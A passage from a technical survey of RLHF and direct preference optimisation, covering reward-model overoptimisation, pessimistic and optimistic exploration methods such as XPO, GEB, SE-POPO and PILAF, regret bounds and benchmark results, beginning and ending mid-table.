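| Offline DPO | 29.6 | 30.4 | 22.1 |
| Three rounds, no penalty | 45.5 | 57.6 | 18.1 |
| Three rounds with penalty | 50.5 | 50.3 | 20.7 |

With the length penalty, the average length was 2,045 characters and the length-controlled win rate was five points higher. Liu and colleagues emphasise that rounds with the penalty beat plain rounds on every chat benchmark. But offline DPO beat both on Arena-Hard, and accuracy on school maths problems fell from 72.0 per cent for the starting model to 65.8 per cent after three rounds with the penalty. Controlling length evidently did not prevent all the harm from optimising against this reward model.

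Rafailov and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for offline DPO. A length penalty changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence, but the policy still overoptimised, perhaps more than before. In the running example, the penalty would help if C scored too highly because of its length, but it could make the error worse if C were a short, confident and false answer.

### Pessimism about disputed scores

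A developer who doesn't know where the errors are can fit several reward models and distrust the scores on which they disagree. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) uses REBEL's squared loss to train the policy to reproduce the score gaps between responses in a fixed dataset. The pessimistic version maximises the policy's improvement over the reference, as measured by whichever plausible reward model shows the least.

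Suppose two reward models both score A at 0 and B at 1, but one scores C at 2 and the other at −1. The improvement over the reference is smaller under the second model if the policy gives C more often than the reference does, and smaller under the first if it gives C less often. The smaller improvement is therefore largest when C keeps its reference probability of 0.001. At β = 0.2, the resulting policy gives A with probability 0.058 and B with probability 0.941, for a true reward of 0.94. Optimising against the first model alone at the same β gives a true reward of −0.19.

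Fisch and colleagues found that distillation, particularly the pessimistic version, did about as well as earlier direct methods when the preference data were unbiased, and significantly better than DPO and IPO when the data were biased. The advantage depends on having at least one reward model that is roughly right. Models fitted to the same labels, none of which involve C, may all extrapolate in the same way and give C the same wrong score.

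The evidence from the refreshed runs is also mixed. Wolf and colleagues found that averaging the scores of successive reward models was not significantly better than using the newest one when the models had 70 million parameters. With 160 million, using either the average or the lowest score gave results close to those of training on all the labels.

Pessimism also leads to worse responses when the optimistic model is right. If people would love C, the policy still gives it only once in 1,000 responses, and with a fixed estimate nobody discovers the mistake.

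### Robust objectives and changing labels

Scarce labels can mislead even when the reward model is flexible enough. In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) distinguish two ways this can happen. A poor response that rarely appears in the data may win its few comparisons by chance, so training makes it more common. Or a good response that the initial policy already favours may lose its few comparisons, so training makes it rarer. They prove that the first problem can make DPO fail even when most of the data concern the best response. In their example with three responses, DPO has at least about a 10 per cent chance of falling short of the best available policy by more than 0.15 on a reward scale from 0 to 1. This holds for any β and any dataset of two or more labels.

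Their first remedy, POWER, trains the policy against a pessimistic reward, one that fits the labels reasonably well but scores the policy as low as possible relative to a baseline. This gives a single loss, much like DPO's. The loss compares the average log-probability per token of the winner and loser, without a reference policy, and adds a term that raises the probability of winning responses. This term favours responses that win often, so a single lucky win for C counts for little against many wins for B.

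POWER does not protect a good response that loses by chance. Rashidinejad and Tian address this by adding dynamic labels, and call the combination POWER-DL. Each label starts at its recorded value and gradually moves towards the value at which the policy would stop changing. On frequently compared pairs, the policy learns the recorded preference before the label has moved far. The policy learns more slowly on rare pairs, so the label gets close to that value first and the policy stays near its starting point.

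They tested both versions on Llama 3 8B, with these length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Prompts and responses | DPO (%) | POWER (%) | POWER-DL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, existing responses | 18.5 | 29.6 | 31.5 |
| HelpSteer2, the model's own responses | 40.9 | 43.5 | 47.2 |
| UltraFeedback, existing responses | 22.5 | 23.7 | 27.0 |
| UltraFeedback, the model's own responses | 44.2 | 46.9 | 49.0 |

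POWER-DL beat DPO in all four settings. It also maintained or improved accuracy on school maths problems, while some other methods reduced it. Rashidinejad and Tian say that the gains are larger on existing responses, which differ more from what the model would write. This is clear for HelpSteer2, but on UltraFeedback the gains over DPO are nearly equal, at 4.5 and 4.8 points.

In the two settings that use the model's own responses, the frozen reward model ArmoRM chose the best and worst of 5 or 10 responses, so each setting amounts to one round with a fixed estimate. The theory fits these settings less well because it concerns chance errors in labels, which average out as a comparison is repeated, whereas a frozen reward model makes the same mistake every time. After three rounds in the running example, C appears in about a fifth of all pairs and wins every one of them, so a method that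 treats frequent comparisons as reliable would treat the error as reliable too.

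## What limited exploration means, and when the policy's own randomness is enough

At the start of training, the policy in the running example gives C once in 1,000 responses. A developer could want to see C because the reward estimate scores it highly and training on it would raise the policy's average score, or because people have never judged it and a label could show that its score is wrong.

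### Searching for scores and searching for labels

Searching for responses with high scores requires computation, because the developer has to keep sampling until one turns up, but each response can be scored without human input. Searching for comparisons whose labels would correct the estimate also requires human judgements. With a fixed estimate, only the first kind of exploration is possible. If response C has a true reward of 2 and the estimate gives it 0, the developer could sample C a million times without learning that it is good. If C's true reward is instead −1 and the estimate gives it 2, a more thorough search only leads to overoptimisation sooner.

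Most RLHF explores passively. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) describes standard online sampling as relying solely on the language model's own randomness. Deliberate exploration instead chooses responses because their reward estimates are uncertain.

The chance that K samples from the reference policy include C is 1 − 0.999^K, which is 0.8 per cent for 8 samples and 63 per cent for 1,000.

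Pairing the best response with the worst makes better use of a rare good response when the policy happens to sample one. If C has the highest score, it becomes the winner whenever it appears, so with 8 responses per prompt it is in 0.8 per cent of the training pairs, compared with 0.2 per cent if each pair were two random responses. But this pairing doesn't make the policy sample C more often. It also depends on the current reward estimate. If the estimate places C between A and B, C is left out of the pair whenever the set also contains both A and B, which is true of about half the sets that include C. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) describes this kind of selection as a heuristic for exploration that has no provable guarantees.

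Sampling at a higher temperature makes C more common. A temperature of τ raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results. Applied to whole responses, a temperature of 2 would raise C's probability from 0.001 to 0.024, and its chance of appearing at least once in 8 samples from 0.8 per cent to 18 per cent. A temperature of 0.7, which Dong and colleagues used for half of their responses, would reduce C to about one response in 17,000. In practice, developers apply the temperature to each token, so the effect on a real response depends on its length and wording.

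A language model has a vast number of rare responses, most of them bad, and a higher temperature makes them all more common. Suppose we replace C with 1,000 responses, each with a probability of one in a million, and only one of them is good. At a temperature of 2, the good one becomes about 440 times as likely. But 44 per cent of all samples are now rare responses, and 999 in every 1,000 of those are bad.

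### How much a comparison reveals

The second kind of exploration requires enough labels as well as an informative response, because a single label can be weak evidence. Suppose two responses differ in reward by d, so that under the Bradley-Terry model the first wins with probability p = σ(d). The slope of the label's log-likelihood with respect to d is 1 − p if the first response wins and −p if it loses. This slope has mean zero and variance p(1 − p). The variance is the Fisher information, which measures how much one label reveals about d. With n labels, the standard error of the estimate of d is about 1/√(n p(1 − p)).

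| Reward gap | Chance that the better response wins | Information per label | Labels needed for a standard error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 16 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 20 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 38 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 89 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | about 600 |

At a gap of 5, one label almost certainly shows which response is better but reveals very little about how much better, because a gap of 7 would also produce near-unanimous labels. The size matters because the KL-penalised objective balances it against the penalty for moving away from the reference. For a large gap d, each label gives roughly exp(−d) information about the gap's size, so the number of labels needed grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. Xie and colleagues regard this as intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model and note that all earlier guarantees for learning from such preferences share it.

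Comparing a response with itself gives no information about preferences. In the running example, 82 per cent of the pairs drawn from the reference policy contain the same response twice, and only two pairs in 1,000 compare C with something else. A real language model rarely writes the same text twice, but two of its responses can easily be alike in every way that people care about.

Measuring the gap between A and C to within a standard error of 0.5 takes 38 labels on that pair. A developer who labelled random pairs from the reference policy would need about 21,000 labels to get 38 for that pair. A developer who knew that C was worth asking about could sample about 1,000 responses to find it, then ask 38 people to compare it with A.

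### How passive exploration can fail

Xie and colleagues prove that online DPO can miss a good response for an extremely long time. Their example has one prompt and two responses, a good one with reward 1 and an ordinary one with reward ½. The reference policy gives the good response with probability ε, which can be as low as exp(−1/(8β)). The learner chooses between only two policies, the reference and the optimal one.

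This choice of ε shows why β matters so much. Moving all the probability to the good response incurs a KL penalty of β log(1/ε), which is 1/8 whatever the value of β. It also raises the average reward by almost ½, which more than offsets the penalty. As β gets smaller, the objective favours responses that are exponentially rarer under the reference policy, and the policy has to find these responses before it can learn to prefer them.

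Training then goes as follows:

1. Online DPO starts from the reference policy and samples two responses. Both are the ordinary one with a probability of at least 1 − 2ε.
2. A person labels the pair. Since the two responses are identical, the label is a coin toss.
3. The implicit-reward gap between identical responses is zero under every policy, so the pair adds the same amount, log 2, to the loss of both policies.
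4. The reference policy still fits the data as well as the optimal one, so DPO can keep it and sample from it again.

After 1/(2ε) rounds, there is about a 37 per cent chance that the good response has never appeared. Until it does, J stays at least 1/8 below its maximum. At β = 0.01, the shortfall is about 3/8.

| β | Probability of the good response | Rounds that online DPO can waste |
|---|---|---|
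| 0.05 | 0.08 | 6 |
| 0.02 | 0.002 | 259 |
| 0.01 | 0.000004 | 134,000 |
| 0.005 | 0.00000000001 | 36 billion |

These values of β are relative to the scale of the rewards. If the rewards were 10 and 5 instead of 1 and ½, the same argument would give 134,000 rounds at the common setting of β = 0.1.

Iterative and offline DPO have the same problem. Iterative DPO samples a large batch from each policy instead of a single pair, but only the total number of pairs matters here. Offline DPO takes all its pairs from the reference policy, and online and iterative DPO do the same as long as their policies stay equal to it. Xie and colleagues stress that this failure differs from the usual one of training on off-policy data, because every response in online DPO is on-policy. Sampling from the current policy makes good responses more common only after the policy has produced one.

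A perfect fixed reward estimate would not help either, because all the responses it scored would be identical. Sampling 16 responses per round instead of 2 would reduce the number of rounds by a factor of eight, but the total number of samples would stay the same.

The example is a worst case. The proof assumes that DPO keeps the reference policy when both policies fit the data equally well, and the opposite choice would give the optimal policy at once. In practice, a network that starts at the reference would stay there anyway, since identical responses produce no gradient. More importantly, a real network generalises, unlike the policy in the example. It may learn from other prompts, or from similar responses to the same prompt, and so make the good response more likely before ever sampling it.

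A policy that changes every round can fail in the same way. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a method that trains a policy to win comparisons against its own current responses, which also works when preferences are cyclic. The paper gives a case in which the method stays a constant distance from its target with probability at least 1 − δ, unless the batches total more than about δ exp(1/(4β))/4. At β = 0.01, the method would still fail at least 95 per cent of the time with batches totalling 900 million.

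### Greedy sampling and logarithmic regret

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. In each round, the algorithm samples one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy, and collects a new label on the pair. It then refits the reward estimate to all the labels so far and adopts the best policy for that estimate. The algorithm is greedy in that it uses the estimate as it stands, with no bonus for responses whose rewards are uncertain. All its exploration comes from the randomness of the two policies. Because it refits the estimate in every round, it can correct the estimated rewards as well as search for responses that score highly.

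They measure performance by regret, which is the shortfall in J added up over T rounds. With rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that the regret is at most a constant times

exp(1/β) × d × log(NT/δ).

Here N is the number of candidate reward functions, δ is the probability that the bound fails, and d is the eluder dimension, which is roughly how many times a reward function that fits all the earlier comparisons can still mispredict a new one.

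As T goes from 1,000 rounds to a million, log T only doubles, while √T, the usual rate without a KL penalty, grows 32-fold. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) had already obtained a logarithmic rate, but with an algorithm that adds a bonus for uncertainty. Wu and colleagues showed that this rate does not require the bonus and also holds for preferences that no reward function can represent.

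The KL penalty makes this possible in two ways. First, it stops the policy from dropping any response. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, the best policy for any estimate gives each response at least exp(−1/β) times its reference probability, and at most exp(1/β) times. A response with a mistakenly low score therefore keeps appearing and collecting labels. Without the penalty, a greedy learner would always give the response with the highest score and might never try the others again.

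Second, the objective is flat near its maximum, so an error in the rewards costs only its square. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, use both facts in a short proof for a learner that observes rewards directly:

- The shortfall in round t is at most 1/β times the mean squared error of the estimate, measured on the responses of a policy that lies between the current one and the optimal one.
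- On the responses of the policies that generated the data, this squared error falls roughly in proportion to 1/t.
- The probabilities that any two of these policies give to a response differ by a factor of at most exp(2/β). The error that matters is therefore at most about exp(2/β)/t.
- Adding up 1/t over T rounds gives about log T.

The resulting bound grows as (1/β) exp(2/β) log T, apart from another logarithmic factor, and no longer contains d. Wang and colleagues extend the result to preference labels.

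### Why the two results agree

The factor exp(1/β) is 2.7 at β = 1, 148 at β = 0.2 and 22,000 at β = 0.1. At β = 0.01 it has 44 digits. Wang and colleagues trace the constants through Wu and colleagues' proof and find that the exponent is actually 2/β, which makes the bound even weaker. With rewards between 0 and 1, the loss in J from a single round is at most 2, so the bound is uninformative until the number of rounds is about as large as the exponential factor. The failure that Xie and colleagues describe ends long before then, since at β = 0.01 it lasts about 134,000 rounds.

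Wu and colleagues leave open whether their exponential factor is necessary. Xie and colleagues' example suggests that some such factor is, because it also applies to the greedy algorithm. Suppose there are two candidate reward functions, the true one and one that gives both responses the same reward. Until the good response appears, both functions fit the labels equally well, so the algorithm may choose the second function, whose best policy is the reference policy. Sampling one response in each pair from the reference then makes no difference, because the current policy is also the reference. The exponent could still be much smaller than 1/β, since the example only requires 1/(8β).

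The exponential factor comes from the greedy algorithm, not from the KL-penalised problem itself. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, study a learner that observes noisy rewards for K unrelated responses. With a bonus for rarely tried responses, its regret grows as (K/β) log² T, and they prove that no algorithm can do better than about (K/β) log T. For a language model, K would be the astronomical number of possible texts, so this approach needs a way to generalise between responses. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) keeps the algorithm greedy and avoids the exponential factor by drawing the second response in each pair from a policy chosen for good coverage.

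The running example shows when the policy's own randomness is enough. Take again the case in which the estimate is right about A and B but scores C at 0 instead of 2:

| β | Probability of C under the best policy | Probability of C under the greedy policy | Shortfall in J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.006 | 1 in 1,170 | 0.004 |
| 0.2 | 0.586 | 1 in 15,600 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 0.996 | 1 in 2,180,000 | 0.54 |

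A smaller β makes C harder to find, and overlooking it does more harm. At β = 1, the greedy policy gives C almost as often as the reference does, so labels will eventually correct its score. The delay matters little, because even the best policy would rarely give C. At β = 0.1, the best policy would give C almost every time, but the greedy policy gives it only about once in two million responses.

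Passive exploration is thus sufficient at a large β partly because the objective is easy to do well on. Ji and colleagues point out that an algorithm with logarithmic regret on the KL-penalised objective may still do poorly on the reward alone.

Experiments on small synthetic problems roughly agree with this. Wu and colleagues tested only β = 1, with six possible responses, and found that greedy sampling did almost as well as methods with a bonus. Wang and colleagues varied β from 2 down to 0.0005 in a problem with three prompts, three responses to each and five candidate reward functions. Over 5,000 rounds, greedy sampling had much lower regret at large and moderate values of β, but the method with a bonus overtook it as β became small. Their theory also predicts a crossover, with the greedy bound being better when exp(2/β) log T is smaller than the eluder dimension d. For T = 5,000 rounds,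 and ignoring constants, d must exceed 63 at β = 1 and 4 billion at β = 0.1. Neither experiment involved a language model, so they do not show where the crossover would be in practice.

The same restriction applies to Kim and colleagues' theorem about on-policy rounds, which requires a first batch of about κ labels. In Xie and colleagues' example at β = 0.01, that would be about 268,000 labels.

### How the base model limits computation

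In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) show that computation separately limits a model's ability to learn rare responses, even if a bonus for uncertainty removes the exponential factor from the number of labels. They count both the responses the learner samples and those it submits for judgement. Like Kim and colleagues, they study linear softmax policies, here with d features and weights θ. The rewards of any two responses differ by at most 1.

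They prove that there are problems on which any reliable learner must do one of two things. It must either have at least an eighth of all possible responses judged, which is out of the question for a language model, or take a number of samples of at least the order of

min { κ, exp(1/(2β)), exp(β²d/2) },

where κ is the density ratio of the optimal policy to the base model. With 8,000 features and β = 0.05, both exponentials are about 22,000. Up to that level, the number of samples has to grow in proportion to κ.

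The proof uses a problem with one good response among many, which the base model almost never produces. A learner could guess values of θ and sample from the corresponding policies, but a policy makes the good response likely only if its θ points in nearly the right direction. With many features, there are exponentially many directions to try. The learner could instead sample from the base model until the response appears, which takes about κ attempts. The limit holds even if the learner can sample from any policy in the class without training it first.

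An algorithm can therefore learn from few labels even when the base model has poor coverage, but it needs good coverage to learn from few samples. Xie and colleagues' algorithm, XPO, needs few labels even when coverage is poor. Foster and colleagues propose SpannerSampling, which also keeps the number of samples within a polynomial of the limit.

Foster and colleagues' theorem concerns a learner that does not yet know the rewards. A developer with a fixed reward estimate can score any response but still has to generate the responses. One way to sample exactly from the target policy is to draw responses from the reference and accept each with a probability that depends on its score. This takes κ draws per accepted response on average, or 586 in the running example at β = 0.2. Training in rounds can reduce the number of draws, but the first round still has to sample C, or a response similar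 enough for the network to generalise from.

For many tasks this may not be a serious obstacle. Foster and colleagues cite several studies finding that existing pretrained models cover the tasks of interest well, so a reasonable number of samples often includes a good response. When it doesn't, a developer can sometimes supply one, as Pang and colleagues did with human-written solutions to maths problems.

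A learner may also be able to search for a response piece by piece. If a good response needs 20 particular choices in a row and the base model makes each one half the time, the whole response appears about once in a million samples, although no single choice is rare. Foster and colleagues prove that if a token-by-token policy can represent the optimum, a learner that explores at each step can replace κ for the whole response with a similar ratio for single tokens. That ratio would be about 2 in this example.

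## Methods that explore deliberately, and what they gain

Suppose that in the running example people have compared A and B often enough to show that B's reward is 1 higher than A's, but nobody has judged C. These labels are consistent with a reward of either 0 or 2 for C. With β = 0.2, a developer who assumes 0 gets a policy that hardly ever produces C, so labels on C hardly ever arrive, whereas assuming 2 gives a policy that produces C 59 per cent of the time.

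The second choice follows the principle of optimism in the face of uncertainty, which means acting on the most favourable view that the data still allow. Xie and colleagues give the usual argument for it. If that view is right, the policy earns a high reward, and if it is wrong, the new labels reveal the mistake and improve the next estimate. The pessimistic methods described earlier act on the least favourable view instead.

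### XPO: a DPO loss with one extra term

Exploratory preference optimisation (XPO), which Xie and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds optimism to online DPO. Each round works as follows:

1. Sample one response from the current policy and one, ỹ, from the reference policy.
2. Ask a person or a stand-in which is better, and add the label to all the earlier ones.
3. Train the next policy to minimise the total DPO loss on all the labels plus α Σ log π(ỹ), where the sum covers every response that the reference policy has supplied so far.

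After the last round, the developer keeps the policy with the highest J on validation data. With α = 0, XPO differs from online DPO only in where the second response comes from.

The extra term lowers the probability of the reference policy's responses. To see why this is a form of optimism, recall that the best policy for a reward r satisfies β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) = r(y) − β log Z. Averaging over the reference policy's responses and rearranging gives

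−β E_ref[log π(y)] = β log Z − E_ref[r(y)] + a constant.

Here β log Z is the highest J any policy can reach if r is correct, and E_ref[r(y)] is the average reward of the reference policy. Among rewards that fit the labels equally well, the extra term therefore favours the one under which the best policy would gain the most over the reference.

In the example, the average log-probability of the reference policy's responses is −3.45 under the optimistic policy, which assumes a reward of 2 for C, and −2.58 under the policy that assumes 0. Both policies fit the labels on A and B equally well, so the method selects the optimistic one for any positive α. About 59 per cent of new pairs then compare C with another response. If C's true reward is 0, each new label raises the optimistic policy's DPO loss by an average of 0.26 more than the other policy's. The extra term offsets this by 0.87α, so the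 method eventually switches to the other policy if α is below about 0.29. Xie and colleagues' theory uses a much smaller α that shrinks as the planned number of rounds grows.

The same tie-break solves the two-response problem on which online DPO could waste 134,000 rounds. The optimal policy gives the ordinary response a lower probability than the reference policy does, so XPO selects the optimal policy after the first label.

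Drawing the second response from the reference policy matters too. Xie and colleagues warn that if both responses come from the current policy, exploration can fail at a small β even when the reference policy has good coverage. Any other fixed policy could supply the second response.

### Coverability

XPO's guarantee replaces the density ratio κ with a quantity called coverability. It measures how well the best possible sampling distribution μ, instead of the actual one, could cover every policy π in the class Π that the learner chooses from:

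C_cov = min over μ of the max over π in Π and y of π(y)/μ(y).

For a single prompt, this equals the sum over responses of the highest probability that any policy in the class gives each one. If the class contains only the reference policy and the optimal policy at β = 0.2, the sum is 0.900 + 0.391 + 0.586, or about 1.9. κ for the same target is 586 under the reference policy.

Xie and colleagues assume that the class contains the optimal policy and that the implicit rewards have a known bound. They prove that XPO comes within ε of the highest J after about C_cov log|Π|/ε² labels, where |Π| is the number of policies in the class. The bound has no factor of exp(1/β), so the number of labels no longer grows exponentially with 1/β. But the coverability C_cov can still be huge. If, for every possible text, the class contains a policy that always produces it, C_cov equals the number of possible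 texts and the guarantee is useless. The guarantee helps only when the policies in the class resemble one another.

The extra term also makes optimisation harder, because the loss becomes non-convex even for simple policies. Xie and colleagues expect this difficulty to grow as β shrinks, which is when exploration matters most.

Xie and colleagues tested XPO in three rounds on a Llama 3 8B model, using the prompts and preference model from Dong and colleagues' recipe but only two responses per prompt. XPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 29.4 per cent, against 27.3 for iterative DPO. On Arena-Hard, XPO scored 27.2 per cent and iterative DPO 24.9. XPO was also more accurate on school maths problems, at 76.0 per cent against 72.9. But the researchers caution that a different random seed can shift the win rates by three to four points, which is more than XPO's lead in either win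 rate.

### VPO, SELM and the General Exploratory Bonus

Two methods proposed just before XPO also add an exploration bonus to DPO: value-incentivized preference optimisation (VPO), by Cen and colleagues, and self-exploring language models (SELM), by Zhang and colleagues. According to Xie and colleagues, VPO's guarantee covers only linear models and its bound grows exponentially as β shrinks, while SELM has no guarantee on the number of labels it needs.

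In October 2025, *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* objected to the theory behind these bonuses. VPO and SELM start from a bonus equal to the highest J attainable under a candidate reward, which is β log Z. Adding 10 to the reward of every response raises β log Z by 10 without changing the predicted preferences or the best policy. Fitting the reward can therefore increase the bonus without any exploration, and the paper proves that under the usual KL penalty the bonus has no effect on the policy.

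With some other measures of distance, the bonus is harmful. For the Hellinger distance and the KL divergence taken in the opposite direction, the bonus is largest when the policy equals the reference, so it pushes the policy back towards familiar responses.

The proposed fix, the General Exploratory Bonus (GEB), cancels this pull by making the reward inside the bonus depend on the reference policy. Under the KL penalty, one version rewards a low average π(y) over the reference policy's responses, and another rewards a high average of 1/π(y). In practice, GEB applies the bonus only to responses that lost their comparison, to avoid suppressing good ones.

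The objection is weaker against XPO than it might seem, because XPO's extra term subtracts the reference policy's average reward from β log Z. Adding a constant to all rewards therefore leaves the term unchanged. The GEB paper acknowledges that XPO, SELM and VPO, as implemented, are special cases of its repaired bonus.

Its experiments used three rounds, with a frozen reward model as the labeller and the judge. These are the win rates over the starting model on held-out prompts:

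| Method | Mistral 7B (%) | Llama 3 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 78.4 | 73.1 |
| SELM | 77.6 | 74.2 |
| XPO | 79.7 | 72.4 |
| VPO | 78.6 | 71.6 |
| GEB, three versions | 79.7 to 81.0 | 74.3 to 75.0 |

GEB beat DPO by one to three points, but it's unclear whether exploration was the cause. The share of distinct four-word sequences in the sampled responses was 84.2 per cent for DPO and between 84.2 and 84.5 per cent for GEB, so variety barely changed. Performance was also stable when the bonus was anywhere from a millionth to a hundredth the size of the main loss. A bonus that small may act mostly as a mild regulariser.

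### Rewards with a wide range

The number of labels in XPO's guarantee also grows with exp(4R_max), where R_max is the largest possible gap between two rewards. This factor is about 55 when R_max is 1 and about 485 million when it is 5. Xie and colleagues regard this growth as intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *Avoiding exp(Rmax) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* that methods need so many labels mostly because they ask for the wrong comparisons. Suppose the reference policy's response has a reward of 0, the current policy's has 5 and the best has 7. The current response beats the reference response 99.3 per cent of the time, and the best one beats it 99.9 per cent of the time. In a thousand comparisons each, the current response would lose about seven times and the best about once. In a direct comparison, the best response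 would beat the current one 88 per cent of the time, so a few labels would show which is better. Methods such as XPO that keep drawing the second response from the reference policy have this problem as soon as the policy improves.

SE-POPO makes two changes. Its bonus depends on the predicted chance of beating the second response, not on the reward, so the bonus cannot grow without limit. After each long block of rounds, it also replaces the policy that supplies the second response with the policy learned in that block.

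A weak second policy is good enough for the first block. If the best response beats it almost every time, a learner that nearly matches this win rate must also win far more than half its comparisons. The learner's reward is therefore higher than the second policy's by at least a constant amount. About R_max such improvements bring the second policy close enough to the best one for the labels to be informative. Chen and colleagues prove that the total number of labels then grows as R_max⁷ instead of exponentially. For R_max = 5, this factor is 78,125, ignoring constants. The proof covers preference probabilities that are linear in known features, with an extension to more general models, and it requires β to shrink as the number of rounds grows.

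After three rounds on Llama 3 8B, SE-POPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 40.1 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 38.2 for XPO and 36.1 for iterative DPO. A frozen reward model again supplied the labels. When the same reward model judged responses to held-out prompts, the three methods were much closer, at 73.3, 73.0 and 72.4. Both exploration methods produced slightly longer responses than DPO. Chen and colleagues suspect that the exploration bonuses favour length, since a term that lowers the probability of sampled responses encourages the model to write more.

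A separate test supports the argument about the second response. In the third round of plain iterative DPO, the win rate over the starting model was 91.2 per cent when both responses came from the current policy and 89.4 per cent when one came from the reference policy.

### Keeping track of past comparisons

XPO treats a response as unfamiliar if the reference policy rarely gives it, even if people have since compared it many times. A method from May 2026 measures familiarity from the comparisons themselves. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, represent each response by a vector of 512 numbers taken from the language model's internal activations. For a pair of responses, ψ is the difference between their vectors. The method, DEPO, adds up the past differences in a matrix V = λI + Σ ψψᵀ, where λ is a small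 constant and I the identity matrix, and gives a new pair an uncertainty of

b = c √(ψᵀ V⁻¹ ψ).

If λ and c are both 1, and people have labelled 100 comparisons along one direction and one along a perpendicular direction, the uncertainty b for a new pair is 0.10 along the first direction and 0.71 along the second. The ideal version of DEPO adds b to the predicted reward gap in SE-POPO's bonus, so the policy earns a larger bonus for responses that differ in ways people have not yet judged.

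The loss that Zhang and colleagues use in practice is harder to justify. To avoid sampling during training, it evaluates the bonus only on stored pairs, where the policy cannot change b. Since b is inside a sigmoid, whose slope falls from 0.25 at 0 to 0.10 at 2, greater uncertainty usually weakens the term's effect. As printed, the term also raises the probability of the second response, whereas SE-POPO's term lowers it.

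Their theory has a similar weakness. The bound on regret over T rounds generally grows with d√T, where d is the number of features. If the sampled pairs vary by at least m in every direction, it grows with √(dT/m). This second rate is never better than the first, though it is meant to be, because the vectors ψ have length at most 1, so m can't exceed 1/d, and the two rates are equal when m = 1/d. The bound also grows exponentially with the scale of the rewards.

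DEPO nevertheless achieved a win rate of 41.6 per cent on AlpacaEval 2 after three rounds, compared with 40.1 for SE-POPO, 38.2 for XPO and 36.1 for DPO, with reported uncertainties of 0.6 to 0.7. Its comparisons also covered the feature space more evenly than DPO's, scoring 0.81 against 0.73 on an index where 1 means perfectly even coverage.

*Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (Jia, 2026) uses the same kind of matrix but trains a separate policy to find uncertain comparisons. The main policy maximises its improvement under the least favourable reward model that still fits the labels. This combines optimistic data collection with a pessimistic final policy, so users need not receive the experimental responses.

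### Choosing pairs without a bonus

The sampling rule in *PILAF* leaves the DPO loss unchanged and alters only the responses that go to the labeller. Half the time, both come from the current policy. Otherwise, one comes from a policy slightly farther from the reference and the other from a policy slightly closer to it. To generate them, PILAF combines the scores, called logits, that the two models give each possible next token:

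- (1 + β) × current − β × reference
- (1 − β) × current + β × reference

At β = 1, the second of these policies is the reference policy. The first, after one exact round in the running example, is the policy that a second round with a moving reference would produce. It gives C 3.2 per cent of the time instead of 0.6 per cent. The experiments used β = 0.1, so the shifts were much smaller.

The rule is meant to make each DPO update useful, not to find uncertain responses. With an idealised form of this sampling, the gradient of the DPO loss provably points in the direction that increases the true J fastest, apart from a second-order error, which is not the case with ordinary sampling.

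They tested the second round of iterative DPO on Llama 3.1 8B, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the labeller and judge. All methods received the same number of labels:

| Sampling method | Average reward | KL from the reference | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the current policy | −10.16 | 35.2 | −13.68 |
| Best and worst of 8 by implicit reward | −10.13 | 32.4 | −13.37 |
| XPO's sampling and modified loss | −10.51 | 22.9 | −12.80 |
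| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.0 | −12.30 |

PILAF reached the other methods' final rewards with about 40 per cent fewer labels and less training time, although generating each of its pairs takes about 1.5 times as much computation. XPO had the lowest reward but the second-best J, because it stayed closest to the reference policy. When the policy changed after every batch, XPO came last on both measures.

SpannerSampling, by Foster and colleagues, addresses the computational limit described in the previous section. Its first phase draws many pairs of responses from the base model and collects judgements only on pairs that differ in directions earlier pairs did not cover. These pairs form a small, varied collection called a spanner, whose size does not grow with the number of responses drawn.

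The second phase repeatedly fits a reward estimate, samples from the corresponding policy and collects new judgements. If a pair lies outside the spanner's coverage, the algorithm sets the estimated reward gap to zero. This keeps an unreliable estimate from moving the policy so far that sampling becomes impossible. The algorithm samples by accepting or rejecting the base model's responses, which again takes about κ draws per accepted response.

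The number of judgements grows only polynomially with the number of features and with 1/β, and the number of draws is κ times another polynomial. After training, the final policy still needs about κ draws for each answer. Foster and colleagues argue that methods such as XPO, which explore only with policies they have trained, cannot match this combination in polynomial time. They report no experiments.

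### Google DeepMind's experiment with 200,000 prompts

Most of the experiments above gained a few points after three rounds. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, March 2026) reported a much larger effect, measured by the number of labels needed to reach a given quality.

The policy was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model trained to follow instructions, but without RLHF. A reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback simulated human preference labels. For each pair of responses, it computed a Bradley-Terry probability and sampled the winner from it. The 200,000 training prompts covered writing, coding, maths, summarisation and other tasks, with one label per prompt. Another 1,000 prompts were used for tuning and 1,000 for the final comparison with the starting model.

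Asghari and colleagues compared four algorithms:

| Algorithm | Source of the labelled responses | Reward model | Choice of pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting model | Fitted once, after all the labels | Random |
| Periodic | Latest policy, replaced every 25,600 labels | Refitted from scratch at each replacement | Random |
| Online | Current policy | Updated after every 64 labels | Random two of 16 |
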